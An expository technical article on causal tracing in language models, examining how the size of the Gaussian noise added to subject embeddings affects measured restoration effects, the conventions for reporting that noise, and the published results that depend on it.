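# How much noise to add to subject embeddings when tracing factual recall in language models

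## How causal tracing finds where a fact is recalled

Causal tracing finds which internal parts of a language model matter when it recalls a fact. An experimenter takes a prompt that the model completes correctly, damages the part of the input that names the subject, and then restores the original internal values one place at a time. If restoring the value at one place brings back the right answer, that place probably carried information the model needed.

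In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing and used it to argue that GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts in its middle layers. They corrupted the subject embeddings by adding random noise. Researchers who trace facts today mostly copy the amount of noise they chose, though how much the results depend on that amount is disputed.

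### The parts of the model

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" becomes seven of them: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in" and "downtown". For each token the model looks up a vector, the token embedding, and passes it through a stack of 48 layers. Every layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (or feed-forward) module, which works on each token's vector separately. Both modules add their output to the vector that is already there:

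state after layer *l* = state after layer *l* − 1 + attention output of layer *l* + MLP output of layer *l*

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer a hidden state. Seven tokens and 48 layers make a grid of 336 hidden states. The model predicts the next word from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. Attention therefore has to move information about the Space Needle from the subject's tokens to "downtown" before the model can predict "Seattle".

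### Three runs on one prompt

In the first run, called the clean run, the experimenter gives the model the ordinary prompt and saves every hidden state. Arora (2023) replicates the Space Needle example in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, where GPT-2 XL assigned "Seattle" a probability of 97.6%. The next most likely token, the first piece of "Bellevue", had 0.3%.

In the corrupted run, the experimenter uses the same prompt but adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens before the first layer. The noise usually has a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings (a noise multiplier of *k* = 3). The words "is in downtown" keep their clean embeddings. In Arora's replication, the probability of "Seattle" fell to 2.6%, just behind "Los" and "San" and just ahead of "Toronto" and "Chicago". The model still predicts large cities, because a city name fits after "downtown",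 but it no longer ranks Seattle first. These numbers come from a single draw of noise and would differ somewhat with another.

The restored run starts from the same noised embeddings, but the experimenter overwrites the hidden state at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture of one clean state and many corrupted ones. Repeating this for all 336 pairs of token and layer shows how much restoring each state alone recovers the prediction "Seattle".

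Some of that map is trivial. The prediction depends only on the final-layer state of "downtown", so restoring that state must return the full 97.6%. The informative states are those at the subject's own tokens, where one clean vector has to make up for noise in the rest of the name.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that restoring clean values in a corrupted run tests whether a state is sufficient to recover the answer, but not whether it is necessary. If the answer needs two components at once, restoring either alone will show no effect. A restored state at layer 15 also carries everything the clean run had computed at that token in the layers below. A large effect there means that the state holds enough by layer 15 for the later layers to produce the answer, though layer 15 itself may have contributed very little.

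### The origin in causal mediation analysis

Causal tracing builds on causal mediation analysis, an older statistical method that splits the effect of a treatment into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. In the textbook example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Aspirin is the intermediate variable. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied this method to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables.

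Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio was about 13.1. This change in the output is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man".

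Meng and colleagues kept this scheme, starting from the noised prompt and swapping in a clean hidden state. Their one large change was to corrupt the prompt by adding noise to the subject's embeddings. Vig and colleagues had replaced one word with another, so both of their prompts were ordinary English, whereas a noised embedding doesn't correspond to any word.

### Measuring the effect

Write P(clean), P(corrupted) and P(restored) for the probability of the correct answer in each run. Then:

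total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

restoration effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

normalised restoration effect = restoration effect / total effect

Meng and colleagues call the restoration effect the indirect effect. In Arora's Space Needle run, the total effect is 97.6 − 2.6 = 95.0 percentage points. If restoring some state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 50%, that state's restoration effect would be 47.4 points and its normalised effect about one half.

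A normalised effect of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Values can fall outside that range. In GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, Meng and colleagues found that restoring states before the last subject token made the answer slightly less likely. Restoring a single state also need not give an effect of 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that swapping the states of all tokens at one layer reproduces the total effect exactly, since every path from the input to the answer crosses that layer. Swapping one token's state leaves the other paths unchanged. In the paper's movie-review example, the two inputs differ in two words, and swapping the state at either word alone in layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as swapping the whole layer.

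There are two ways to average the normalised effect over many facts, and they can give different results. One is to divide the mean restoration effect by the mean total effect, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do when reporting their results. The other is to compute the ratio for each fact and average the ratios, as Park and Jo (2026) do in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. If restoration recovers 25 of 50 points for one fact and 2 of 2 for another, the first method gives 52% and the second gives 75%. The per-fact average gives facts that the noise barely affected the same weight as facts whose recall it destroyed.

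Probability is only one way of scoring an answer. A model first assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The main alternative to probability works on the raw scores:

logit difference = logit(correct answer) − logit(chosen wrong answer)

The same effect formulas work with the logit difference in place of P. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this score because each module adds its output to the residual stream, and these additions translate roughly into additions to the logit difference. Their effect on probability depends on where the probability starts. A module that raises the answer's logit by 2 and leaves the others unchanged would move an answer at 0.2% to about 1.5%, but an answer at 30% to about 76%.

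Probability also has a floor. If the corruption has already pushed the correct answer close to zero, a component that works against the answer can hardly lower it further, and so it goes unnoticed, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show. ("Activation patching" is the general name for copying saved internal values from one run into another.)

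The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when the wrong answer becomes less likely, so it helps to check the two logits separately. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* for Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose feed-forward modules consist of many small "experts". Restoring one expert's contribution raised the logit difference by 0.463 on average, of which 0.394 came from an increase in the correct answer's logit and 0.069 from a decrease in the wrong answer's.

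Adding noise to a subject does not determine which wrong answer to use, because the noised subject has no corresponding answer. Lu and colleagues used the false answers in CounterFact, a dataset of facts that Meng and colleagues built. For a road in Virginia, for example, the false answer is "Milan". Zhang and Nanda used the answer for another real subject, such as "Rome" (the answer for the Colosseum) when the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower.

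The choice of score can change where recall seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda noised the subject in GPT-2 XL, restored MLP outputs at every token, and summed the effects at the last subject token and at the middle subject tokens. The last token's total was 1.74 times the middle tokens' total when scored by probability, but only 0.77 times when scored by logit difference. Meng and colleagues' emphasis on the last subject token is therefore partly due to their scoring by probability.

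Experimenters also choose how much to restore at once. Meng and colleagues found almost no effect from restoring the output of a single attention or MLP module, because each module adds little to the residual stream. They therefore restored module outputs from ten adjacent layers together, at the same token, and recorded the result at the middle of that window.

### The GPT-2 XL experiment

Meng and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows, in the loose sense that when the model continued a prompt, the right answer appeared before any other capitalised word. The average probability of the correct answer in the clean run was therefore only 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject lowered this average to 8.47%, measured over ten fresh noise samples per subject. The average total effect was 18.6 points.

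| What they restored | Where the effect was largest | Average restoration effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, subject tokens | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, window centred on layer 17 | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, window centred on layer 32 | about 8 points | about 43% |

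The first row is the headline result. One vector out of the whole grid, at the last token of the subject, recovers 8.7 / 18.6, or about 47%, of what the noise took away. (Meng and colleagues' appendix says that this restoration raised the score to 15.0%, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points. The appendix gives the same 15.0% for the MLP window, where it fits, so the main text's 8.7 is probably the right figure for the single state.)

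The average score across prompts peaks at layer 15, but individual facts peak at other layers. When Meng and colleagues took the highest-scoring state at the last subject token for each prompt, the average rose about 11 percentage points to 19.5%.

The other two rows compare MLP and attention modules. At the last subject token, restoring MLP windows recovered 6.6 points, while restoring attention windows recovered 1.6. Attention mattered at the end of the prompt, where the model has to retrieve the answer. Meng and colleagues then restored a hidden state while holding the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Doing the same with attention outputs produced no such change. From this they proposed that middle-layer MLP modules take in a representation of the subject and output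 stored facts about it, and that attention in the high layers later copies the result to the last token.

The 6.6 points come from restoring ten layers together, which can have a larger effect than the sum of the layers' separate effects. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of restoring windows of three, five and ten layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times, respectively, the peak from restoring each layer separately and summing the effects. Their single-layer MLP peak, at layer 15, was fairly weak.

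Causal tracing gives broadly the same results in newer models, with exceptions. Park and Jo found the early MLP site at the last subject token, and the late attention site, in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, found the subject-token pattern in a Llama 2 model, using the original collection of known facts. But Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models and found that early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs in the Qwen family and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen. Park and Jo also saw some early attention in Qwen, but its contribution was secondary. The results may differ because of model size (1.5 billion versus 7 billion parameters) or scoring, since Choe and colleagues averaged raw probability gains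 and Park and Jo normalised per fact.

The peak can also shift when the same fact is worded differently. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such traces, reports decisive layers of 16, 12 and 20 for three phrasings about the Eiffel Tower that all lead to "Paris".

### Why the corruption sets the scale

Park and Jo, and Choe and colleagues, all kept the noise at three standard deviations, so although their results on LLaMA models agree with the 2022 result, they don't show whether it holds under a different corruption. It might not, because every number above depends on the corrupted run. Experimenters subtract it as the baseline to get the restoration effect, and it also determines the total effect they divide by.

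In the 2022 averages, restoring the layer-15 state raised the probability of the correct answer from a baseline of 8.47% to roughly 17.2%, a gain of 8.7 points. If weaker noise had left the probability at 15% instead, the total effect would shrink to 12 points. A state that restored the probability to the same 17.2% would then account for a gain of 2.2 points, or 18% of the total.

In practice the 17.2% would change too. The restored run contains one clean state, or one window of them, and the rest is still computed from the noised embeddings. The noise therefore also affects the other inputs that later layers combine with the clean state.

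## What noise of three standard deviations does to an embedding

To corrupt a prompt, an experimenter adds a separate random vector to the embedding of each subject token:

noised embedding = clean embedding + *k* · σ · *z*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and *k* is the noise multiplier. The vector *z* has the same number of coordinates as the embedding, *d*, and each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In GPT-2 XL *d* is 1,600, so adding noise to the four tokens of "The Space Needle" takes 6,400 draws.

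At *k* = 3, the noise in a typical coordinate is about three times as large as the value it is added to. Under rough assumptions that leave a fair margin for error, a decoder with access to the model's embedding table could still name the original token almost every time. This suggests that Park and Jo are mistaken when they write that the corruption "removes subject information". The model gets the fact wrong because its layers can't use a vector so unlike the ones in its training.

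### A standard deviation, written like a variance

Meng and colleagues write the noise as N(0; ν) and set ν to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The second entry in N is usually a variance, but ν is a standard deviation because it is a multiple of one. Arora's replication code also uses it this way, multiplying standard normal draws by 0.1346 to produce noise with a standard deviation of 0.1346.

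Mistaking 0.1346 for a variance would give a standard deviation of 0.367, its square root, and a noise multiplier of about 8.2 instead of 3.

Recent papers follow the usual convention but use σ for different quantities. Park and Jo write N(0, ν²) with ν = 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the embeddings. Lu and colleagues write N(0, σ²I), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and already includes the factor of three. Using one paper's value of σ in the other's formula makes the noise three times too strong or too weak.

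### What σ is the standard deviation of

GPT-2 XL's embedding table has 50,257 rows, one per token, and 1,600 columns. Researchers have reduced such tables to a single σ in several ways:

- Meng and colleagues sampled token embeddings over a body of text, so a common token such as "the" counts every time it occurs.
- Park and Jo used only the tokens that make up the subjects, and estimated σ separately for each model.
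- Lu and colleagues took the standard deviation of the whole embedding matrix, where every token counts once, however rare it is.

These estimates can differ because token embeddings in trained models vary in length. The length depends partly on how often a token occurs in the training data, and names contain many uncommon tokens. If the embeddings of subject tokens are 20% longer than the average over the whole table, noise of *k* = 3 by the whole-table estimate is only *k* = 2.5 by the subject-token estimate.

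Pooling all the coordinates into one number adds a further complication. The variance of all the entries in the table is the sum of two parts:

pooled variance = average variance within a coordinate + variance of the coordinates' means

Only variation across tokens within a coordinate helps to tell tokens apart, because a coordinate with the same value for every token carries no information about which token it is. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,599 coordinates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.04 and the last one equals 1 for every token. The pooled σ is then 0.047, so the one uninformative coordinate raises the noise on all the others by about 18%.

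An experimenter could avoid this by scaling each coordinate's noise to that coordinate's standard deviation. The total amount of noise would stay about the same if the coordinates' means are near zero, but more of it would go to the coordinates that vary most. In one test, Meng and colleagues also matched the correlations between coordinates, by drawing noise with the same mean and full covariance as the token embeddings.

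Meng and colleagues also tried uniform noise, with each component between −3σ and +3σ, and found effects large enough for tracing but smaller than with Gaussian noise. The uniform noise was weaker, with a standard deviation of 3σ/√3, or about 1.7σ, compared with 3σ for the Gaussian noise. This difference alone could explain the smaller effects.

### The published noise levels

Few papers report σ itself, but several report the final noise level, and dividing that by three gives σ if the multiplier was three. For example, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used noise of 0.094, "following" Meng and colleagues, to trace 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It found almost no relation between the layers that causal tracing identifies and the best layers for editing a fact.

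| Model | Source | Standard deviation of the noise | σ implied by *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Meng and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| GPT-2 XL | Arora | 0.135 | 0.045 |
| GPT-J | Meng and colleagues | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| GPT-J | Hase and colleagues | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| GPT-NeoX | Meng and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.010 |

Some of the spread is deliberate, because Meng and colleagues lowered the noise for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX "to match embedding magnitudes", which are smaller in these models than in GPT-2 XL. Noise of 0.1 would be about twelve standard deviations in GPT-J, if their σ for that model is right.

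The two GPT-2 XL values are harder to reconcile. One version of Meng and colleagues' appendix gives 0.1, while another gives only the rule of three standard deviations. If Arora's σ of 0.045 is correct, noise of 0.1 corresponds to *k* = 2.2. The passage that gives 0.1 also reports how far the noise lowered the correct answer's average probability, so the best-known numbers in this literature may come from noise closer to two standard deviations than to three. Alternatively, Meng and colleagues may have estimated a σ of 0.033 from different tokens, which would make 0.1 three standard deviations.

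For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues' σ of 0.025 and Hase and colleagues' σ of 0.094 differ by a factor of 3.8, which is too large for a rounding difference. Leaving out the factor of three would turn 0.025 into 0.075, and confusing a variance with a standard deviation would turn it into 0.158, so neither mistake explains 0.094. If 0.094 is right, Meng and colleagues traced GPT-J at *k* = 0.8, and if 0.025 is right, Hase and colleagues used *k* = 11.

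Two weak pieces of evidence suggest that the second reading is closer. Meng and colleagues got clear traces from GPT-J, although they report that noise of one standard deviation is too weak for tracing. In Hase and colleagues' Space Needle example, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, a larger drop than the one to 2.6% in Arora's GPT-2 XL run. However, this compares only one prompt in each of two different models. Anyone with the GPT-J weights could settle the question by computing the standard deviation of the embedding table.

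### Three is still the default

Researchers have kept using Meng and colleagues' multiplier on newer models. In 2026 Park and Jo used *k* = 3 on their LLaMA and Qwen models and on two masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of predicting the next one. Lu and colleagues used it on Qwen3 and on Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model.

Noise of three standard deviations has also been used beyond facts about named subjects. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examines how language models weigh an analyst's presentation when they estimate a number. The researchers added noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings to the tokens of the presentation, a much longer span than a subject's name, and averaged over ten draws of noise.

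Noise at *k* = 3 did not reliably corrupt every prompt by a useful amount in any of these three papers. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* the noise hardly moved the model's estimate in some conditions. Dividing by such a small total effect gives extreme recovery scores, so the researchers capped them at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Park and Jo met the same instability when they compared models at matched confidence, and excluded facts that the clean model gave a probability below 0.1. Lu and colleagues kept only facts with a sufficient margin between the correct and the wrong answer in the clean and noised runs. This filter and a requirement that answers be single tokens left 65.6% of the facts they scanned for Qwen3 and 44.1% for Mixtral. Published averages at *k* = 3 therefore often describe the prompts on which noise of that size worked.

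*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which traces how certain trigger tokens make a model change language, is an exception. The paper describes its corruption as standard and credits it to Meng and colleagues, but its noise has a standard deviation of 1σ. It also replaces the embedding with noise instead of adding noise to it, which affects the token quite differently even though the two formulas look alike.

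### How the vector's length and direction change

The effect of the noise on a whole vector is easy to work out for an idealised embedding. Suppose that its *d* coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Its squared length is then a sum of *d* terms that average σ², which comes to about *d*σ². By the same reasoning the squared length of the noise is about *k*²*d*σ². For the sum of the two vectors:

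|clean + noise|² = |clean|² + 2 (clean · noise) + |noise|²

The middle term is the dot product of two unrelated vectors. Its positive and negative parts mostly cancel, and for *d* = 1,600 and *k* = 3 it is typically about 1.5% of the total. Without it:

length of noised embedding ≈ √(1 + *k*²) × length of clean embedding

At *k* = 3, the noised embedding is about 3.2 times as long as the clean one. With Arora's σ for GPT-2 XL, its length increases from about 1.8 to about 5.7.

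The cosine measures how far two vectors point the same way, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product of the clean and the noised embedding is about *d*σ², because the noise again contributes almost nothing, so:

cosine ≈ *d*σ² / (σ√*d* × σ√*d* × √(1 + *k*²)) = 1 / √(1 + *k*²)

With noise of *k* standard deviations, the cosine similarity between the noised and clean embeddings is 0.71 for *k* = 1, 0.45 for *k* = 2, 0.32 for *k* = 3 and 0.24 for *k* = 4. At *k* = 3 the two embeddings point about 72 degrees apart.

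Different draws of noise have almost the same length but point in nearly perpendicular directions. A bound in *The Typical Set of a High-Dimensional Gaussian Distribution* implies that in 1,600 dimensions the squared length of a Gaussian vector falls within about 12% of its expected value at least 99% of the time. Meng and colleagues averaged over ten draws, and therefore over ten directions of roughly equal strength. Lu and colleagues used a single draw per fact, so each of their results depends on one direction.

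### Why the token's identity survives

A cosine of 0.32 is very high for unrelated vectors in 1,600 dimensions, although it would be low in two or three. Cosines between unrelated vectors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, which is 0.025 here, so 0.32 is nearly 13 standard deviations above the mean.

A decoder that holds the full embedding table can identify the token by comparing the noised vector with every row. The right token scores about 0.32, while the other 50,256 tokens score near 0, with a maximum of about 0.11. The chance that the decoder picks the wrong token is around one in 10¹⁶.

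Information theory gives the same answer in bits. In Claude Shannon's formula for a channel that adds Gaussian noise, each coordinate can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits. The signal variance here is σ² and the noise variance is *k*²σ², so σ cancels:

capacity = (*d*/2) × log₂(1 + 1/*k*²)

For *d* = 1,600 and *k* = 3, this is 800 × 0.152, or about 122 bits. Picking out one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes log₂(50,257), or 15.6 bits. The noised embedding has room for nearly eight times the information needed to identify the token.

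| *k* | Length relative to clean | Cosine with clean | Capacity at *d* = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 800 bits |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 258 bits |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 122 bits |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.24 | 70 bits |
| 8.6 | 8.7 | 0.12 | 15.5 bits |

The capacity stays above what a GPT-2 token needs until about *k* = 8.6. Decoding fails gradually as the noise approaches that limit, because the embedding has a finite number of dimensions (1,600). The comparing decoder would misread a few tokens in ten thousand at *k* = 5 and about a third of them at *k* = 8.6. With GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, the capacity at *k* = 3 is about 311 bits and the limit is roughly *k* = 13.7. The same multiplier therefore hides less in a wider model, at least from an ideal decoder.

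Real embeddings break the assumptions in several ways, and it is worth checking how much each one matters:

- *Shared components.* If part of σ² comes from values that all tokens have in common, only the rest distinguishes them. At *k* = 3 the capacity stays above 15.6 bits as long as about an eighth of σ² distinguishes tokens.
- *Few directions.* The embeddings may vary mostly along a small number of directions. If all the variance lay in 100 of the 1,600 dimensions, the capacity at *k* = 3 would still be 74 bits, because the noise spreads evenly over all the dimensions and most of it would miss those 100.
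- *Similar tokens.* The capacity formula treats embeddings as random points, but some tokens have close neighbours. For two tokens whose clean embeddings have a cosine of 0.9, noise of *k* = 3 would make the decoder prefer the wrong one about once in 700 draws. For closer pairs, such as spelling variants of one word, errors would be more common.
- *Position.* GPT-2 adds a vector for the token's position to its embedding before the noise goes in. A decoder can subtract this vector because it is the same for every token at that place, but lengths and cosines change if one measures them on the sum.

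None of these comes close to eliminating the margin at *k* = 3, but a badly wrong σ could. If Hase and colleagues' noise really was eleven standard deviations, an ideal decoder would still have about 23 bits per token in GPT-J, which could well be too few to identify the token in a real embedding table.

A transformer is very different from this decoder. Training fits its first layers to clean embeddings and doesn't reward them for recovering a token from a vector three times too long and 72 degrees off. In Arora's run, the four noised tokens of "The Space Needle" should have been easy to identify in principle, yet the probability of "Seattle" collapsed. If the assumptions hold even roughly, most of that drop comes from the noise disturbing attention and normalisation inside the model, and little comes from missing information.

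Meng and colleagues' test with covariance-matched noise points the same way. That noise had no multiplier, so its overall size was about that of *k* = 1, and yet it lowered the correct answer's probability enough for tracing, while ordinary spherical noise at *k* = 1 did not. Counted in bits, the matched noise is if anything the gentler of the two. It makes noise and signal equally strong in every direction, which leaves *d*/2 = 800 bits if the embeddings vary in all 1,600 dimensions. Spherical noise of the same total size leaves at most that many, and fewer the more unevenly the embeddings vary. So the amount of information left does not predict the damage to the model. (This assumes that Meng and colleagues added the matched noise to the embedding, as they did with the spherical kind. If they overwrote the embedding with it, the token's identity would be gone and the comparison would tell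 us nothing.)

In the restored run, the noised embeddings of the other subject tokens still identify those tokens, but in a form that the model mostly fails to use. Restoring a clean state may therefore bring back "Seattle" by supplying information that the later layers could not extract, or by making the noised states around it easier to use. A large restoration effect is compatible with both explanations.

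Removing the token's identity requires overwriting the embedding, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* does. A fresh random vector of standard deviation σ carries no information about the original token and has a cosine near 0 with its embedding, but is about as long as an ordinary embedding. Adding noise at *k* = 3 instead leaves the identity in place and makes the vector about three times as long. Overwriting with a constant vector also removes the identity, without randomness.

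## How noise strength changes the size of the restoration effect

Meng and colleagues also tried noise of one standard deviation (*k* = 1). The average total effect became so small that they had trouble making out the effects of restoring individual states, though they don't report how small it was. Their main text's description of causal tracing as "robust under different noise configurations" therefore holds only when the noise is strong enough.

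Restoring a state seldom raises the correct answer's probability by much more than the noise lowered it. The usual noise lowered that probability by 18.6 points (the total effect), and restoring the clean state at layer 15 recovered 47% of the loss. If weaker noise lowered the probability by only 1 point and the state still recovered 47%, the restoration effect would be about half a point, and the differences between neighbouring layers would be smaller still.

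Once the noise is strong enough to swamp the subject's embeddings, the model's answer depends on the rest of the prompt. After "is in downtown", for example, the model still favours large cities however much more noise is added to the subject, so the total effect levels off. The restoration effect may also level off, or it may fall because the restored clean state is surrounded by noisier states. One test by Meng and colleagues hints at a fall. When they also added noise to the token after the subject, the restoration effects shrank somewhat, which they attributed to the model losing some of its ability to read the relation between subject and answer.

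### One expert at four noise levels

Lu and colleagues measured how the effects grow from *k* = 1 to *k* = 4 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each of this model's 48 layers has 128 experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Using noise of *k* = 3 and 128 facts, they first found that restoring the clean feed-forward output at the last prompt token recovered the most at layer 44. Among the experts in that layer that were active for at least half of the facts, they chose the one with the largest average effect.

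They then varied only the noise on 128 other facts, keeping the layer and the expert fixed. To restore the expert, they added the difference between its clean and noised contributions at the last token. They scored answers by logit difference, so the total effect is the drop in that score.

| *k* | Total effect | Restoration effect (95% interval) | Facts with a positive effect | Normalised effect |
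|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.259 | 0.098 (0.040 to 0.165) | 43% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.909 | 0.406 (0.280 to 0.546) | 55% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.697 | 0.459 (0.339 to 0.587) | 66% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.004 | 0.478 (0.356 to 0.605) | 67% | 8.0% |

The last column is the mean restoration effect divided by the mean total effect. Lu and colleagues report the other columns but not this ratio.

The total effect follows an S-shaped curve as noise increases. The first standard deviation of noise adds 1.26 logits to the effect, the second 3.65, the third 0.79 and the fourth 0.31. Noise of *k* = 1 divides the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 3.5, *k* = 2 by about 135, *k* = 3 by about 300 and *k* = 4 by about 400. Most of the increase comes between one and two standard deviations, and the usual *k* = 3 lies on the flat part of the curve.

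At this site, the restoration effect grows almost in proportion to the total effect. The raw restoration effect is 4.7 times larger at *k* = 3 than at *k* = 1, while the normalised effect stays near 8% throughout. Someone comparing raw effects from two papers with different noise could therefore mistakenly conclude that the expert matters in one and hardly at all in the other.

The evidence for a constant 8% is weaker at low noise. Dividing the limits of each interval by the mean total effect gives a rough range of 3% to 13% at *k* = 1, compared with 6% to 10% at *k* = 3 and *k* = 4. The effect also varies widely between facts. At *k* = 1, restoring the expert did nothing or made things worse for more than half of them. For 13 of the 128 facts, the expert made no contribution in the clean run, so restoring it could at most undo its contribution in the noised run.

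Lu and colleagues did not reselect the layer or the expert at each noise level, so their sweep can't show whether a search at *k* = 1 or *k* = 4 would have led to a different choice.

### Why the share stayed constant, and where it might not

A constant share is not very surprising at layer 44, which has only a few layers after it. The logit difference is roughly a sum of the modules' contributions, so restoring the expert there mostly returns its own part of the total change. If stronger noise changes all the parts in proportion, each part's share stays the same. At *k* = 3, restoring the feed-forward output of the whole layer recovered 0.901, or about 16% of the total effect.

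The state that Meng and colleagues emphasise is at the last subject token, in layer 15 of 48. To affect the answer, it has to be picked out from the noised tokens around it and carried to the end of the prompt by later attention layers. Stronger noise could interfere with this, in which case the share would fall as *k* rises. Their result with the extra noised token suggests that such interference happens, though they changed the number of noised tokens, not the noise strength.

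The score matters too. A share that is constant in logit difference will usually not be constant in probability, which is what Meng and colleagues used. Consider a made-up fact with only two possible answers and a clean logit difference of 5, so that the correct answer starts at 99.3%. If the noise and the restoration move this fact by the averages from the Qwen3 sweep, its probabilities are:

| *k* | After the noise | After restoring the expert | Gain in points | Share of the total effect |
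|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 97.9% | 0.2 | 13% |
| 2 | 52.3% | 62.2% | 9.9 | 21% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 44.1% | 10.8 | 16% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 37.1% | 10.3 | 14% |

When effects are measured by probability, the same expert seems most important at *k* = 2, and its raw effect peaks at *k* = 3. If the clean logit difference were 2 instead of 5, the expert's share would fall steadily from 10% at *k* = 1 to about 1% at *k* = 4. So the 47% that Meng and colleagues found for the layer-15 state may not hold at other noise levels, even if the state's share of the change in logits stayed the same.

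The first row also shows one reason the effect of weak noise can be hard to see in probabilities. A loss of 1.26 logits is substantial, but it lowers the probability by less than 2 points when the model is very sure of the fact. This can be only part of the explanation for GPT-2 XL, because the correct answer's average probability there was 27.0%, so the model was far from certain about most facts.

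### The claim that slightly weaker noise lets the model recover

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend other kinds of corruption over Gaussian noise, partly because its success is "highly sensitive to the noise level". They add that if the noise is just slightly lower than in Meng and colleagues' work, the model can recover the correct completion. If that is right, *k* = 3 is close to the level at which corruption fails, and slightly underestimating the standard deviation of the embeddings could ruin an experiment by leaving the model able to answer correctly.

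Heimersheim and Nanda credit this to Zhang and Nanda, but the January 2024 version of that paper describes no test with weaker noise. It sets the noise to three standard deviations for every task, from factual recall to arithmetic. The footnote is missing a verb ("Zhang and Nanda (2023) that if the noise level..."), so it is unclear whether Heimersheim and Nanda meant that the earlier paper had measured the recovery or only mentioned it. The claim may come from the paper's first version, from 2023, or from unpublished experiments. Nanda is an author of both papers, and Heimersheim and Nanda present their guide as advice from their own experience.

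The closest result in Zhang and Nanda concerns a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". They added full-strength noise to only the second "John", which lowered the probability of the correct name from 48.1% to 12.9%. But the model still had clean embeddings of both names from earlier in the sentence, and we can't infer the effect of weaker noise from this result.

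Lu and colleagues' sweep tests the claim more directly and mostly counts against it. Reducing the noise from *k* = 3 to *k* = 2 lowered the total effect by only 14%, while going from *k* = 2 to *k* = 1 lowered it by about three quarters. The second drop is consistent with Meng and colleagues' failure at *k* = 1, but noise of one standard deviation is not "slightly lower" than three.

This evidence does not settle the matter. Qwen3 is much newer and larger than GPT-2 XL, whose curve could be steeper or shifted to the right. Lu and colleagues also measured the logit difference between the correct answer and one wrong answer, not whether the model still produced the correct completion. If noise reduced a clean logit difference of 10 by 4.9, the model could still answer correctly.

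If Arora's estimate of the embeddings' standard deviation is right, the original noise may also have been closer to *k* = 2.2 than to *k* = 3. A value "slightly lower" than 2.2 is near where the Qwen3 curve starts to drop steeply. Heimersheim and Nanda could then be right about the noise that Meng and colleagues actually used, while an experimenter who really uses three standard deviations would have some room for error. Tracing GPT-2 XL at several values between *k* = 1 and *k* = 3 would settle this with little compute.

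### Whether the model repairs weakly noised inputs

Models often cope with damaged text, and something similar could explain why they cope with weak noise. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied this in five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained two small transformers without MLP modules to continue arithmetic sequences such as "2, 4, 6, 8". These were trained only on clean sequences, but the larger one still got about half of its answers right when 40% of the numbers in a sequence were corrupted.

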